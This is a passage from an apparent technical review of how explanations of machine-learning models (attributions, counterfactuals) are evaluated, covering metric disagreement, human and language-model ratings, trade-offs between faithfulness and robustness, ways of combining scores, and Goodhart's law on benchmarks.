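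This is more direct evidence against the metrics than disagreement, although even a decision tree can have more than one reasonable explanation. Suppose a tree works like the earlier program that looks at the bank statement only if the payslip is missing. For an applicant with both, a tester might take "payslip" as the correct explanation. But if the payslip were deleted, the tree would use the bank statement and reach the same decision, so a deletion metric would give this explanation a poor score. The metric measures whether deleting the payslip changes the decision, while the tester's answer identifies the document the tree used.

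### Faulty instruments or several qualities under one name

Low agreement among faithfulness metrics may mean that they measure a single quality badly, or that they measure different qualities that share a name. Shanklin and colleagues similarly distinguish errors in measuring a fixed target from choices that the word "faithfulness" leaves open.

If two metrics disagree because one is faulty, better sampling or more realistic baseline values may fix it. But if they measure different qualities, more data will not make them agree, and researchers should give them different names.

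Psychologists have a formula that helps to separate the two. Random error in either test lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, top-first deletion with one replacement colour had an average correlation of 0.65 with the same metric using the other colour, which can serve as a rough estimate of its reliability. Its average correlation with single deletion was 0.17. If single deletion were equally reliable, the true correlation between the two metrics would be 0.17/0.65, or about 0.26, and they would mostly measure different things. But if single deletion's reliability were only 0.05, the true correlation would be about 0.95, and they would measure almost the same thing.

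Tomsett and colleagues estimated single deletion from only 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, so its disagreement with another metric could come from a difference in what the two measure or from noise in the estimate. Repeating it with another 100 pixels would have given an estimate of its reliability. Researchers who report that two metrics disagree should therefore also report how consistent each metric's results are when it is repeated.

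Metrics can disagree because one is faulty or because they measure different things. Monotonicity in DocXEval was faulty, since even slight noise could reduce its score to 0. In the small lending model, there is no measurement error, but the metrics still disagree because they test different deletions. Deleting features one at a time gives Q a correlation of +1 and P a correlation of −1, while deleting them in pairs reverses both.

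Compactness has the same problem. Saifullah and colleagues found correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 among entropy, sparseness and a third metric calculated from the attribution alone. Effective complexity had little or no correlation with any of them, which is unsurprising, since it partly measures output-completeness. Removing random error would probably not make it correlate closely with the other three.

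### Whether people's ratings separate the properties

The second question is whether different properties yield different results. Much of the direct evidence comes from people's ratings of explanations, so it concerns perceived quality.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), 206 participants each rated the same 30 counterfactuals on seven qualities, including feasibility (whether someone could make the suggested changes) and trust (whether the changes would bring about the desired outcome). The researchers excluded ten participants for careless or confused answers.

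Domnich and colleagues then used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations among many ratings. They chose three factors. A loading in the table is the correlation between a rating and a factor.

| Rated quality | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Feasibility | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
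| Fairness | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Understandability | 0.37 | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Complexity | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Share of all variance | 40.5% | 16.4% | 9.0% |

The factors together account for 65.9% of the variance. Five of the seven ratings belong mainly to the first factor, which looks like a general impression that the counterfactual is good. The second is mostly understandability. The third is hard to interpret and accounts for less variance than a single rating contributes (one seventh, or 14.3%).

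Counterfactuals may have more than three qualities, because ratings of separate qualities can correlate for other reasons. Domnich and colleagues found that some participants gave generally high ratings and others generally low ones, which alone makes ratings rise and fall together. They had also altered some counterfactuals to widen the range of quality. If the deliberately bad ones were each bad in several ways, the ratings would correlate even if people could tell the qualities apart.

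The two qualities that stand out, understandability and complexity, were also measured in unusual ways. The understandability question was about whether participants had understood the phrasing, and was mainly meant to identify those with poor English. Complexity used a scale from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Satisfied participants tended to choose values near 0, while dissatisfied ones chose the extremes more often. Factor analysis is based on straight-line relationships, so it can miss a pattern in which both ends of the scale are bad. Complexity may therefore be less independent of the other qualities than its low loadings suggest.

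Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, tested both forms of validity directly. Their 166 participants compared two explanations of why a system had labelled a product review fake or genuine. A language model wrote one explanation, and the other highlighted important words. The participants gave 996 sets of ratings on satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort).

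To test convergent validity, Naveed and colleagues calculated the *average variance extracted* (AVE), the average share of the variation in answers to a quality's questions that the quality accounts for. All six qualities exceeded the usual minimum of 0.50, with values from 0.59 to 0.79. For example, people answered the questions about trust consistently.

They used two standard checks of discriminant validity. Under the *Fornell–Larcker criterion*, the square root of a quality's AVE should be larger than its correlation with any other quality. Satisfaction and understandability failed this check because their square roots were 0.87 and 0.84, but their correlation was about 0.99. Trust and decision support also failed, with a correlation of 0.96.

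The other check, the *heterotrait–monotrait ratio*, divides the typical correlation between questions about different qualities by the typical correlation between questions about the same quality. If questions about trust correlate with one another at 0.70, questions about decision support do too, and the two sets correlate with each other at 0.67, the ratio is 0.96. Values above 0.85 or 0.90 suggest that the two sets measure the same thing. Every pair among the five qualities other than cognitive load had a ratio of at least 0.88. Cognitive load was clearly separate, with ratios of 0.21 to 0.36.

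Naveed and colleagues attribute the overlap to a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every specific judgement. Their design probably strengthened it. Participants said which of two explanations was better on each quality instead of rating each explanation separately, and most of them strongly preferred the written one. Someone with a clear favourite can easily choose it six times. Cognitive load was also the only quality whose scores the researchers had to reverse, so it may have seemed distinct partly because some participants missed the change of direction.

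The written explanations scored significantly better on all six qualities. Given the overlap, these results are much closer to two findings than six: people liked the written explanations more and found that they took less effort. Naveed and colleagues kept the six qualities separate because earlier work treats them as different concepts, but call the distinctions provisional.

Overlap in people's ratings does not show that the corresponding computed metrics overlap. An applicant who likes an explanation may call it clear, complete and trustworthy without examining each quality, but no such overall impression affects the calculation of entropy or infidelity.

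### Ratings from a language model

Ratings from a language model are easy to collect, but they are still judgments. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and score explanations from five methods on eight qualities. The main analysis used 9,988 sets of ratings.

Clarity, simplicity and interpretability were strongly correlated. This isn't surprising, since the prompts were about how clearly the explanation was presented, how intuitive it was to understand and how understandable it was overall. Faithfulness and transparency were also closely related, while actionability was less closely related to the other properties.

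The simplicity and faithfulness ratings varied mostly for different reasons. The role the model was playing accounted for about 71% of the variation in simplicity but only 7% in faithfulness. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness and 19% in simplicity. This is some evidence that the language model distinguished the two qualities.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared a language model's faithfulness ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations with two computed measures. The ratings had a correlation of −0.13 with a deletion metric and 0.75 with a measure of stability. These results are not evidence that the model could measure faithfulness, since its ratings appear to be much closer to stability.

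Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that SHAP explanations were generally both more stable and rated more faithful than LIME explanations. This difference could account for the entire correlation between stability and faithfulness. If there were equal numbers of each, every SHAP explanation beat every LIME explanation on both scores, and the two scores were unrelated within each method, the rank correlation would still be about 0.75. Calculating the correlation separately for SHAP and LIME would show whether the scores are also related within each method.

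The language model may have been rating the methods' reputations, because the prompt named the method behind each explanation. It also could not delete a feature and see how the explained model responded. Its ratings correlated with those of human participants at 0.69, but the participants were not testing the explained model either. This agreement supports using a language model to predict people's impressions, but not to check whether an explanation is true.

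### Overlap among computed scores

*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) approaches computed metrics through the mathematics of explanations. It puts the attributions for all of a model's possible outputs on one input into a matrix, where each column is the attribution for one output, scaled to add up to 1. The matrix's *singular values*, σ₁, σ₂ and so on in descending order, measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions.

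Maeß and colleagues derive two factors from these values:

stability = 1/σ₁

sensitivity = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Stability is high when the explanation does not amplify noise. It differs from continuity because it concerns changes in the output being explained, while continuity concerns changes in the input. Sensitivity, much like contrastivity, is meant to capture whether different outputs get different explanations. The combined score is the product of stability and sensitivity.

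Three explanations of a model with two features and two outputs show how the factors work.

| Explanation | Attribution for "cat" | Attribution for "dog" | Singular values | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Uniform | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 5, 1 | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

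The separate explanation gets the best combined score, as it should, but the noisy one has by far the highest sensitivity. Sensitivity is always at least σ₁, so an explanation with low stability automatically has high sensitivity. The two factors help describe a trade-off, but part of that trade-off comes from their definitions.

Researchers introduced entropy as a check for noise, but Maeß and colleagues found that it also gives bad scores to stable heatmaps that spread relevance over too many pixels to distinguish one class from another. They see this as a strength, calling entropy a fairly holistic measure. But it weakens discriminant validity, because a bad score could come from noise or from excessive smoothing, which need opposite fixes. Entropy also did not reflect obvious noise in some SmoothGrad heatmaps, where a few very strong pixels dominated the rest.

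Metrics that overlap in this way can still give their best scores at different settings. Layer-wise relevance propagation has a setting, γ, that gives more weight to positive contributions. For one ImageNet network, the combined score was best at γ = 0.04, while entropy and a deletion metric were best at γ = 0.3. Maeß and colleagues use γ = 0.3 to illustrate low sensitivity. For SmoothGrad, each of the three metrics was best at a different noise level.

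These results do not reduce explanation quality to two dimensions. Maeß and colleagues derived the factors from the matrix, not from patterns in the scores of many existing metrics. The calculation also does not include correctness. If someone swapped the attributions for "cat" and "dog" in the separate explanation, both attributions would be wrong, but the singular values and all three scores would stay the same.

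A fuller test of discriminant validity would correlate many computed metrics both within and between properties. Correlations should be higher within a property than between properties, even when metrics of different properties share a procedure such as deletion. Saifullah and colleagues have scores suitable for this test, but they report correlations only within faithfulness and within compactness.

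In Saifullah and colleagues' rankings, compactness, at least, does not merely repeat the other computed properties. Attention Rollout, which combines a model's attention weights across its layers, ranked first on robustness but among the worst on compactness. LIME ranked near the top on compactness but was not among the four best on faithfulness. The evidence for separating faithfulness from robustness is weaker, because Occlusion, raw attention and Integrated Gradients were among the four best on both. Those three methods may simply be good, and a comparison of only 13 methods cannot rule that out.

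## Conflicts between properties and the problem of combining scores

Even if every metric measured its property perfectly, a developer would often have to give up some of one property to get more of another. One explanation method may score higher on correctness and another on continuity, and someone has to choose between them.

### Why true explanations and steady ones can differ

Suppose part of a bank's model gives applicants no points for savings below a threshold and one point for each unit of savings above it. If x is an applicant's savings minus the threshold, this part of the score is max(0, x). One applicant is just above the threshold, at x = 0.1, and another is just below it, at x = −0.1. The gradient with respect to savings is 1 for the first applicant and 0 for the second.

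A developer wants to report weights w₁ and w₂ that match these gradients, but also wants the weights to be similar, because the applicants are. The developer can minimise

(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 0)² + r·(w₁ − w₂)²

The first two terms are the squared error. The last term is the squared difference between the weights, multiplied by a number r that the developer chooses. The best weights add up to 1 and differ by 1/(1 + 2r).

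| r | Reported weights | Squared error | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 and 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| growing without limit | approaching 1/2 and 1/2 | approaching 0.5 | approaching 0 |

No pair of weights brings both the error and the difference to zero. The first gains in similarity add much less error than the last. Raising r from 0 to 0.1 removes 31% of the squared difference and adds an error of only 0.01. Raising r from 1 without limit removes only another 11% and more than doubles the error.

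Correctness and similarity conflict here because the model treats the two applicants differently. If the gradient were 1 for both, weights of 1 and 1 would be perfectly correct and perfectly similar.

The result also depends on what counts as correct. If the first applicant's savings fell by 0.2, to x = −0.1, the score would fall by 0.1. A weight of 1/2 predicts this exactly, while a weight of 1 predicts a fall of 0.2. For the second applicant, a weight of 0 wrongly predicts that raising savings by 0.2 would leave the score unchanged, and 1/2 is again correct. The weights of 1/2 therefore predict these larger changes best, although they match the gradients worst.

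Some instability is unnecessary, and removing it can also make an explanation more accurate. For example, sampling more orders of arrival makes estimated Shapley values steadier and more accurate.

### What smoothing costs

SmoothGrad is the usual test case for this conflict. It averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of an input, which gives the gradient of a blurred model whose output for each input is the average of the original model's outputs for nearby inputs. SmoothGrad is therefore a good explanation of the blurred model, and how well it explains the original depends on how much the two models differ.

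Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that blurring a non-robust model in roughly this way makes its explanations more robust, but that for SmoothGrad it can also make them less faithful. They report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for a different kind of stability. More smoothing made heatmaps less sensitive to chance differences in training, but moved them further from the plain gradient.

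In that comparison the plain gradient is the standard of correctness, so any change that smoothing makes counts as a loss. Yeh and colleagues instead used infidelity, which tests an explanation's predictions about larger changes to the input. On images of handwritten digits, they increased SmoothGrad's smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2. Sensitivity fell throughout, while infidelity fell at first and then rose, so moderate smoothing improved both properties, as the savings example would suggest.

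The size of the effect in practice is also uncertain. Klein and colleagues added SmoothGrad to the methods in their benchmark and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness or robustness. SmoothGrad mainly made the heatmaps less complex.

Another option is to change the model. Tan and Tian prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so making the model robust also makes its explanations robust. Yeh and colleagues likewise found that when a network was trained to resist adversarial inputs (inputs altered to mislead it), its explanations had both lower sensitivity and lower infidelity for every explanation method they tried.

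But a model with steady outputs can still have unsteady gradients, as the small lending model does where the two proofs of income are almost equally strong. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) also dispute the common belief that robust classification and robust explanations go together in image classifiers. A developer who has made a classifier's decisions robust should therefore still test whether its explanations are robust.

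In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace much of the noise in gradients to sharp transitions in the networks themselves. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother heatmaps by explaining a surrogate for the network, and they measure the resulting distortion, which they call the "explanation gap". They also train networks to depend less on fine detail, which should leave less noise to smooth away.

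### Setting the trade-off directly

Most explanation methods settle these conflicts implicitly, through their design. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, propose letting the user settle them. Their method, POE, finds the explanation E that minimises

λ₁·L₁(E) + λ₂·L₂(E) + …

Each L is a loss, which is a penalty for falling short on one property, and each λ is a weight that the user chooses. They consider four properties:

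- *Faithfulness*: the squared distance between the explanation and the model's gradient. An alternative version compares the model's output with the output that the explanation predicts.
- *Robustness*: the squared distance between the explanations of different inputs.
- *Smoothness*: the squared difference between the weights of similar features within one explanation, such as neighbouring pixels.
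- *Complexity*: the sum of the absolute weights.

The savings example is the smallest case of this problem, with one feature, two inputs and two losses. When the user knows all the inputs in advance, a computer can solve larger cases in much the same way. For inputs that arrive later, Tadesse and colleagues use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from noisy observations. They treat the gradients at a sample of points as the observations and the ideal explanation as the unknown function. As they added sample points, the results quickly approached those of the direct solution.

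Experiments compared POE with four alternatives, mainly on simple functions such as cubics, sine waves and exponentials. Two of the alternatives, SmoothGrad and LIME, have a setting δ for the size of the neighbourhood they sample. For the cubic, a larger δ made SmoothGrad less faithful and no more robust. For the exponential, changing δ could make both SmoothGrad and LIME less faithful and less robust. These results are counterexamples to the common assumption that a larger δ gives up some faithfulness for more robustness.

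A little algebra explains the results for SmoothGrad. The table gives the average gradient when the noise has a standard deviation of δ.

| Function | True gradient | SmoothGrad's average | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3δ² | less faithful, equally robust |
| eˣ | eˣ | e^(δ²/2) · eˣ | less faithful and less robust |
| sin x | cos x | e^(−δ²/2) · cos x | less faithful, more robust |

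For the cubic, smoothing adds the same amount to every explanation, so the differences between them stay the same. For the exponential, it multiplies every explanation by a number above 1 (1.65 when δ = 1), which widens the differences. Smoothing narrows the differences, as people expect, only for the sine wave. Tan and Tian's result that smoothing increases robustness must therefore depend on conditions that the exponential does not meet.

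The other two alternatives, AGG and MOFAE, handle several properties at once. AGG takes a weighted average of existing explanations, here three from SmoothGrad and three from LIME, so it can do no better than the best mixture of those six. MOFAE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate explanations and keeps the best. It produces a varied collection, but the user can't steer it towards a particular balance of properties, and it sometimes missed large parts of the possible range. POE covered the whole range for most functions. On small problems it took under a hundredth of a second per setting, compared with 33 seconds for AGG and 41 for MOFAE. POE is slower when the chosen properties require it to solve a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem.

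POE's win on quality is unsurprising because the comparison scored every method on the losses that POE minimises. The finding about δ is more informative because it contradicts what many users of SmoothGrad and LIME assume. The main experiments also penalised differences between explanations equally for all pairs of inputs, however far apart. This is closer to requiring one explanation for the whole model than to requiring continuity, which concerns only similar inputs.

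Users also cannot tell how much faithfulness they lose by choosing a particular λ unless they know the units of both losses. Suppose a feature's gradient is 0.3 and the user chooses its weight in the explanation by minimising the squared error plus λ times the absolute weight, with λ set to 0.2. The best weight is then 0.2, a third below the gradient. If the bank reports its scores out of 100 instead of out of 1, the gradient becomes 30 and the best weight is 29.9, so the same λ has almost no effect.

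### Whether any model can satisfy all four properties

Tadesse and colleagues state that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. Perfect faithfulness requires the explanation to equal the gradient at every input, and perfect robustness requires it to be the same at every input. Both can hold only if the gradient is the same everywhere, which makes the model linear.

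A model must be linear for all four losses to reach zero together, but linearity is not enough. For the linear model 0.7·a + 0.3·c, the explanation (0.7, 0.3) is perfectly faithful and robust, but its complexity loss is 1. The explanation (0, 0) would reduce that loss to 0 but would be unfaithful. If the user also treats a and c as similar features, equal weights would lower the smoothness loss, but they would be unfaithful too. All four losses can be zero only if the model's gradient is zero everywhere, which means the model ignores its input.

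The conflict with complexity depends partly on the complexity formula. If the user measured complexity by entropy, the explanation of the one-feature model 0.7·a would be perfectly compact as well as faithful and robust, because all the importance lies on a single feature. The alternative version of faithfulness also weakens the claim, because on the bank's records, where a and b always agree, the fixed weights (0.7, 0, 0.3) predict every score of the small lending model exactly, even though that model is not linear.

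### How an irrelevant method can decide the winner

For example, a developer might score two explanation methods on correctness and robustness, where higher is better. Method A scores 0.9 on correctness and 0.4 on robustness, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Klein and colleagues describe normalising and averaging such scores as common practice. One way to normalise is to rescale each metric so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. A then gets 1 and 0, B gets 0 and 1, and their averages tie at 0.5. Adding a third method, C, can break the tie by changing the range of scores on either metric.

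| Methods compared | A's average | B's average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | tie |
| A, B and C = (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.83 | B |
| A, B and C = (0.7, 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |

A and B have not changed. Adding a C that scores 0 on correctness stretches the correctness scale, so the gap between A and B on that property shrinks from 1 to a third, while their gap on robustness stays at 1. Adding a C that scores 0 on robustness halves the robustness gap instead. Nobody would choose either version of C, because B beats the first on both properties and A beats the second on both. But a researcher could make either A or B win by choosing which version of C to include.

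Removing methods that another method beats on both properties first does not fully solve the problem. If C scored (0, 1), neither A nor B would beat it on both properties, but adding it would still make B win. If C scored (1, 0) instead, adding it would make A win. It is safer to fix the ends of each scale in advance, for example by giving 0 to a random explanation and 1 to the best score any explanation could reach. But the best possible score is often hard to calculate, and for infidelity it differs between models.

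### What each way of combining scores assumes

| Procedure | Result for A and B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights on the raw scores | A if correctness counts for more than 57%, B if less | a known rate of exchange between the properties |
| Average rank | tie | every step in a ranking is worth the same |
| Minimum thresholds | B if both scores must reach 0.5, A if correctness must reach 0.7 | a surplus on one property cannot make up for a failure on another |
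| Dropping methods that another method beats on every property | keeps both | more of each property is always better |
| Reporting the whole profile | no choice | readers can weigh the scores themselves |

Fixed weights always produce a ranking, and adding a third method cannot change the order of the first two. But they let a very good score on one property make up for a score on another that is low enough to make the explanation useless. A constant explanation, with a correctness of 0 and a robustness of 1, would rank above both A and B if correctness had a weight of less than 25%.

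Average ranks avoid the problem of units. They also limit the influence of extreme scores, a few of which can dominate the average of a metric that has no upper limit. Klein and colleagues use ranks for both reasons. For each metric, they take the median score within each combination of dataset and model, average the medians, and rank the explanation methods. They then report the average and standard deviation of each method's ranks within a property.

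Reporting the standard deviation alongside the average rank is useful because an average can hide large differences between metrics. On images, an attention-based version of layer-wise relevance propagation had an average faithfulness rank of 7.5 out of 17. It came first on three of the 11 faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, so hardly any of its ranks were close to the average.

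Even with ranks, an irrelevant method can decide the winner. With C = (0, 0.5), A's average rank is 2 and B's is 1.5, so B wins. With C = (0.7, 0), A's average rank is 1.5 and B's is 2, so A wins.

Equal weights also involve a judgement about what matters. Klein and colleagues don't combine their three properties into one score, but their results on images show how the choice of weights could change the ranking. Expected Gradients has average ranks of about 6 for faithfulness, 4 for robustness and 17 for complexity, where 1 is best. Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation has about 12, 11 and 1. If the three properties are weighted equally, Expected Gradients averages 9 and layer-wise relevance propagation ranks slightly better with 8. If all 20 metrics are weighted equally, Expected Gradients ranks clearly better, with 7 against 10, because 11 of the metrics measure faithfulness and only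 three measure complexity.

Minimum thresholds are good at excluding degenerate explanations. A constant explanation fails any reasonable threshold for correctness, however robust it is. But if the threshold is 0.5, a method that scores 0.49 fails and one that scores 0.51 passes, although the difference may be noise. It is also possible that several methods pass, or none.

Dropping only the methods that another method beats on every property requires the fewest assumptions, but it removes few methods when there are many properties. If 17 methods had unrelated scores on different properties, about 3 would remain on average with two properties, and about 15 with seven. The constant explanation would also remain, because nothing can beat it on robustness.

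A full profile shows every score, but one covering all 41 groups of metrics from Dembinsky and colleagues would be very long. Summarising a profile in a picture can bring back the problem of combining scores. On a radar chart with scores of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, the shape has an area of 0.72 if the two high scores are adjacent and 0.40 if they are opposite, so the explanation's apparent quality depends on the order of the axes.

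### One number or several

The practical case for a single score is that the bank has to send applicants some explanation. If it chooses A over B, it is acting as if correctness counted for more than 57% of a weighted average, even if nobody wrote that weight down. Publishing the weight at least lets critics dispute it.

There is also a case in principle. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, a work of philosophy about causal explanation in general, propose measuring an explanation by how much it helps the listener:

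goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

Suppose a refused applicant has time to fix one thing before reapplying and thinks that debts and missing documents are equally likely to be the reason. The applicant will be approved, for a reward of 1, if and only if they fix the real reason. Without an explanation, the expected reward is 0.5. A correct explanation raises it to 1, so its goodness is 0.5, while a false one lowers it to 0, so its goodness is −0.5. Telling the applicant something they already knew has a goodness of 0.

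Harding and colleagues argue that familiar virtues of explanations, such as simplicity and fit with the listener's knowledge, follow from this definition, so nobody has to weigh them separately. They note that philosophers of science have doubted that any one weighting of these virtues is privileged. Their proposal seems right about what the properties are for, but it still requires weights. When a listener might face several decisions, their formula multiplies the reward from each by the probability that the listener will face it. A bank would have to estimate those probabilities for thousands of applicants, along with what each applicant already believes and wants.

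The argument against a single score is that it hides a value judgement in what looks like a measurement. It can also discard information that a developer needs. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select the sentences that support their answers. It ranks systems by a joint score that multiplies measures of the answer by measures of the selected sentences. A system with perfect answers and half-right sentences therefore gets the same score as one with half-right answers and perfect sentences, although the two need different fixes.

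Schuff and colleagues also argue that some properties can vary independently. Suppose an explanation is both faithful and plausible, and someone keeps the explanation but replaces the system with one that reaches its answers differently. The explanation is as plausible as before but no longer faithful, so no single score can track both properties through the change.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the separate scores, exclude methods that score below a minimum for correctness, and report the range of weights over which each remaining method has the highest combined score. A statement such as "A is better if correctness gets more than 57% of the weight" is nearly as short as naming a winner, and readers with different priorities can use it. The ranges are harder to describe when there are many properties, but a developer can still check whether the winner changes under a few plausible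 sets of weights.

### When developers aim at the metric

Developers will try to score well on whichever procedure a field adopts, and the score may then stop measuring the property. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people target it.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how to inflate comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's confidence when a tester deletes the highlighted words. They built a wrapper around a text classifier, with a second model that detects whether an input is an ordinary text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words removed. The wrapper returns the classifier's usual output for an ordinary text, complete confidence in the predicted class for the highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that class for a text without them.

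The table gives comprehensiveness scores on film reviews, where each method highlights a tenth of the text.

| Highlighting method | Original classifier | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews did not change, and neither did the highlighted words. But random highlighting with the wrapper scored far better than LIME without it.

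Few developers would build such a wrapper on purpose, and an inspector with access to the code would notice it. The more realistic danger is that a model trained to score well on comprehensiveness will learn something similar, since texts with missing words are easy to recognise. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to catch explanations that merely encode the predicted label, such as highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Similar simple encoding schemes could still get the best possible scores.

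Comprehensiveness also has a weakness that is easier to exploit. The score cannot exceed the model's original confidence, so a developer can raise the maximum possible score just by making the model more confident. Under Hsia and colleagues' sign convention, where higher sufficiency is better, greater confidence lowers the maximum sufficiency score. A model with 95% confidence can score up to 0.95 on comprehensiveness but only 0.05 on sufficiency. This conflict comes entirely from the formulas, and adding the two scores removes it because the original confidence cancels out. This is one of the few cases where a combined score is easier to interpret than its parts.

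Evidence of Goodhart's law in ordinary use is weaker. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten real systems from the Wikipedia leaderboard and five artificial ones. They then correlated the joint score with people's ratings for the real systems submitted within each 12-month period. The correlations fell over time from moderately positive to weak or negative. Developers' focus on the score may well have caused this, but each period covers only a few of the ten systems. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, which would lower the correlations even if developers hadn't gamed the score.

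Methods such as POE make the problem harder to avoid because they minimise the losses directly. Optimising for a metric can produce misleading explanations, as Zhang and McMillan found when they optimised heatmaps for insertion. A developer who has used a metric to build an explanation should therefore test the result with a different metric of the same property, preferably one that works differently.

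### Evaluation cards

In May 2026, Gipiškis and Kurasova proposed that every paper introducing a metric should include an *evaluation card*, a one-page form modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with AI models. It has 12 fields in four sections:

- *Identity*: the metric's name, the properties it targets, and which of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation it belongs to.
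- *Scope and context*: the models and data it suits, and its assumptions.
- *Implementation and validation*: whether code is available, the evidence that the metric works, how someone could game it, and when it is known to fail.
- *Relationships and limitations*: how it relates to other metrics, which property should take priority when they disagree, and where nobody should use it.

The fields on gaming and disagreement are the most valuable, because papers rarely discuss either. In their example card for the deletion metric, Gipiškis and Kurasova recommend that when deletion and insertion scores conflict, users should prefer deletion if they need to know which features the model cannot do without, as in a safety audit.

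The same example also shows that the form has no field for whether a high score is good or bad. The card describes successful gaming of the deletion metric as a "high" score, but a low score is usually considered good on this metric. Anyone averaging scores from several cards would need to know whether high or low is good on each one.

Gipiškis and Kurasova hope to spread the cards through conference checklists, starting with workshops, and suggest that language models could fill in the factual fields while authors handle those that require judgement. They accept that a card cannot settle which properties an explanation should have. To complete the field on disagreement, a metric's inventor must also say which property matters most where the explanation will be used, which the inventor often cannot know. The bank would be better able to say, so papers and companies that use metrics to choose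 an explanation method need a card at least as much as papers that introduce metrics.

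## Choosing properties by what the explanation is for

A bank that knows why it needs explanations could use properties to shorten its search for a method. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each use of an explanation requires certain information.
2. A property describes whether an explanation carries that information.
3. Developers can therefore use properties to rule out unsuitable methods before paying for studies with people.

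*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the argument with two loan tasks. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change may need only the few most influential factors. An employee checking whether the model used an illegal attribute, such as gender, needs an accurate list of every factor, however small its influence.

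They also argue that comparing named methods teaches researchers little. A study may find that LIME works best without showing why, so researchers can't tell whether the result will hold for a new task. Results may differ even on the same task. For what-if questions about a model, Valerie Chen and colleagues found that LIME worked best, while Hase and Bansal got better results with a different method.

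### Simulated users and real ones

To test the argument, Nofshin and colleagues built XAIsim2real, a procedure that tries out explanations on simulated users and then tests the most promising ones on people. They chose three tasks:

- *Forbidden feature*: did the model use a feature that it was not allowed to use?
- *What-if question*: if one feature changed by a given amount, would the output go up or down?
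- *Prediction*: what will the model output for this input?

They made four kinds of attribution for each model. The "faithful" kind followed the model as closely as possible. The "sparse" kind gave non-zero numbers to only two features, the "robust" kind was the same for every input, and the last kind was both sparse and robust. They made these three as faithful as those limits allowed.

The simulated user was a decision tree that applied at most two yes-or-no tests before giving an output. It learned each task from 10 solved examples, with numbers rounded to one significant figure because people may ignore the later digits. For the prediction task, it also received the sum of each feature's value multiplied by its attribution. A version with a limited "cognitive budget" received this sum for only the two features with the largest attributions.

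Nofshin and colleagues tested 18 combinations of task, artificial model and budget. Ten showed clear differences between the explanations, and the researchers tested four of those with real participants. The participants diagnosed imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and a timer imitated the limited budget. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each saw one kind of explanation, studied 10 solved examples and answered 30 questions. The groups were small, with a median of 10 people.

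| Task | Best for simulated users | Significant results, all participants | Significant results, better half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | faithful | faithful beat the other three | the same |
| What-if question | robust | robust beat sparse | robust beat the other three |
| Prediction | faithful and sparse, equally | faithful beat sparse and robust combined | faithful beat both robust kinds |
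| Prediction against the clock | sparse | none | sparse beat the other three |

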